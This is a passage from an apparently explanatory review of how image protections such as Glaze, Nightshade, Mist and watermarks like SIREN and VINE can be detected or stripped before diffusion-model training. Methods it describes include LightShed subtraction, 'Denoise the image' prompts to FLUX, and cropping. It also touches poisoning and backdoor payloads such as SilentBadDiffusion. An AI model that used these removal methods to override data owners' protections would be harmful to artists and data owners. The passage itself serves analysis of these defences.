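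Martin, Chan and Ma (2025), in *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, describe how LightShed uses these examples. An autoencoder learns to suppress the content of a picture and output only the alteration, $\hat\delta$. For an unaltered picture, that output should be nearly blank. LightShed therefore measures the entropy of $\hat\delta$, roughly how much information it contains, and flags the picture if the entropy exceeds a threshold. It then subtracts the alteration:

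$$x_{\text{clean}} = x - \hat\delta$$

Foerster and colleagues report that LightShed detected 99.98% of Nightshade images and wrongly flagged no clean ones. It performed far better than any detector Duan and colleagues tested. The attacks differ, but much of the gap is probably because LightShed was trained on thousands of examples of the kind of image it had to detect. An attacker who keeps their software private doesn't supply those examples. However, Foerster and colleagues say that a single model can recognise several kinds of alteration, which would help if a private method resembled a public one.

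Martin and colleagues found that these alterations are easy to recognise because Glaze and Nightshade's changes follow the structure of the picture in regular ways that a network can learn, rather than being spread like random noise. Applying both tools to the same picture makes it easier to detect.

Subtraction should in principle do less damage than compression, because it doesn't change a picture where $\hat\delta$ is zero. In practice, the damage depends on how accurately the network reconstructs the alteration. The detection rate doesn't measure that accuracy, and the only outside evidence on quality, from 2026, concerns a different tool.

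In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) tested LightShed on cat pictures protected with Mist, another program meant to stop generators from learning from an image. They used textual inversion on the cleaned pictures and on unprotected ones, then had people compare the generated cats. In over 85% of pairs, people preferred the cats generated from unprotected pictures. Pleimling and colleagues conclude that LightShed fails to remove Mist.

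The study's own control makes that conclusion doubtful. Participants found no significant difference between cats generated by models trained on unprotected pictures and those from models trained on uncleaned Mist pictures. LightShed may therefore have damaged the pictures rather than failed to repair them. The study had 15 participants and about 20 pairs per condition, too few to settle the question. It is also not fully independent, because one of its researchers, Murtuza Jadliwala, helped develop LightShed.

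Nightshade's creators say they can update it to counter such tools. A new version might well defeat the current LightShed, but once artists can download it, people who want to train a new detector can too. For now, limited access may keep some developers from using LightShed, since its project page says the code is available only on request and for research.

### Asking an image editor to remove the noise

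Pleimling and colleagues' main finding is that a developer may not need a specialised tool to clean protected images. They gave the images to ordinary image-to-image models with an instruction such as "Denoise the image". Their most relevant test used SIREN, an invisible mark that data owners add to pictures, designed to survive fine-tuning. They cleaned 819 marked Pokémon drawings, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on them, and checked 1,000 outputs for the mark.

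| Cleaning method | Outputs in which the mark was detected | LPIPS of the cleaned drawings | KID of the outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.016 | 0.070 |
| Regen-VAE, a specialised mark remover | 59.1% | 0.085 | 0.071 |
| DiffPure, regeneration in pixel space | 10.1% | 0.215 | 0.084 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 14.7% | 0.122 | 0.100 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 0% | 0.136 | 0.100 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 0.1% | 0.121 | 0.112 |
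| FLUX | 1.6% | 0.050 | 0.071 |

LPIPS and KID both measure distance from the clean drawings, so lower is better. Cleaning with FLUX removed nearly all of the payload with almost no loss in the generator's quality, while Stable Diffusion XL removed slightly more but clearly reduced quality. The trade-off therefore depends heavily on the cleaning model, and it has become more favourable to the defender as these models have improved.

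Pleimling and colleagues tried eight prompts and chose the one that removed the mark best. A developer who doesn't know about the mark can't choose a prompt this way, though the choice made only a moderate difference in another of the paper's tests.

Even when the owner anticipated the cleaning by building the denoising model into the process that creates the mark, detection fell from 99% to zero. In a similar test with UnGANable, which protects portraits from manipulation, 3 of 17 redesigned alterations survived.

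Redrawing can make images less faithful to the originals, and quality scores can miss this. In the cat study, people judged the results after cleaning with GPT-4o to fit the description better than those from unprotected pictures in over 80% of pairs. That suits a developer who wants attractive images, but one who needs faithful images, such as medical scans, would be training on another model's redrawn versions, which may not match the originals.

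### Which payloads survive?

Coarse patterns survive cleaning better than fine ones. VINE, a watermark that occupies the broad, soft patterns of an image, was still detectable in 87.8% of images after FLUX had redrawn them. Pleimling and colleagues noticed that much of the mark sat at the edges, and trimming 0.7% of the picture cut detection to 6.6%. They designed the trimming to target this mark, whereas the redrawing used no information about it. Detection was measured in the images themselves, not in the output of a generator trained on them.

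SpectralCanary, the coarse mark, did reach the generator's output, even when Ho and colleagues had regenerated the training images. Their processing was generic, and a developer who knew about the mark might remove more of it. Both marks are meant to be invisible in the finished picture, so these results don't show that an attacker could preserve a more noticeable payload in the same way.

For disguised images, the evidence is indirect: a simple horizontal flip weakened Lu and colleagues' harder disguises until they optimised them for it.

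None of these experiments tested cleaning on planted logos, the scattered pieces of SilentBadDiffusion or swapped photographs. JPEG compression is unlikely to remove a visible logo. Regeneration might distort a small one, since Jang and colleagues had trouble keeping logos sharp when they redrew parts of a picture, but it would distort genuine small details just as much. The pieces in SilentBadDiffusion are larger and would probably survive. Swapped photographs contain nothing to clean, so the developer would have to change which images are in the set.
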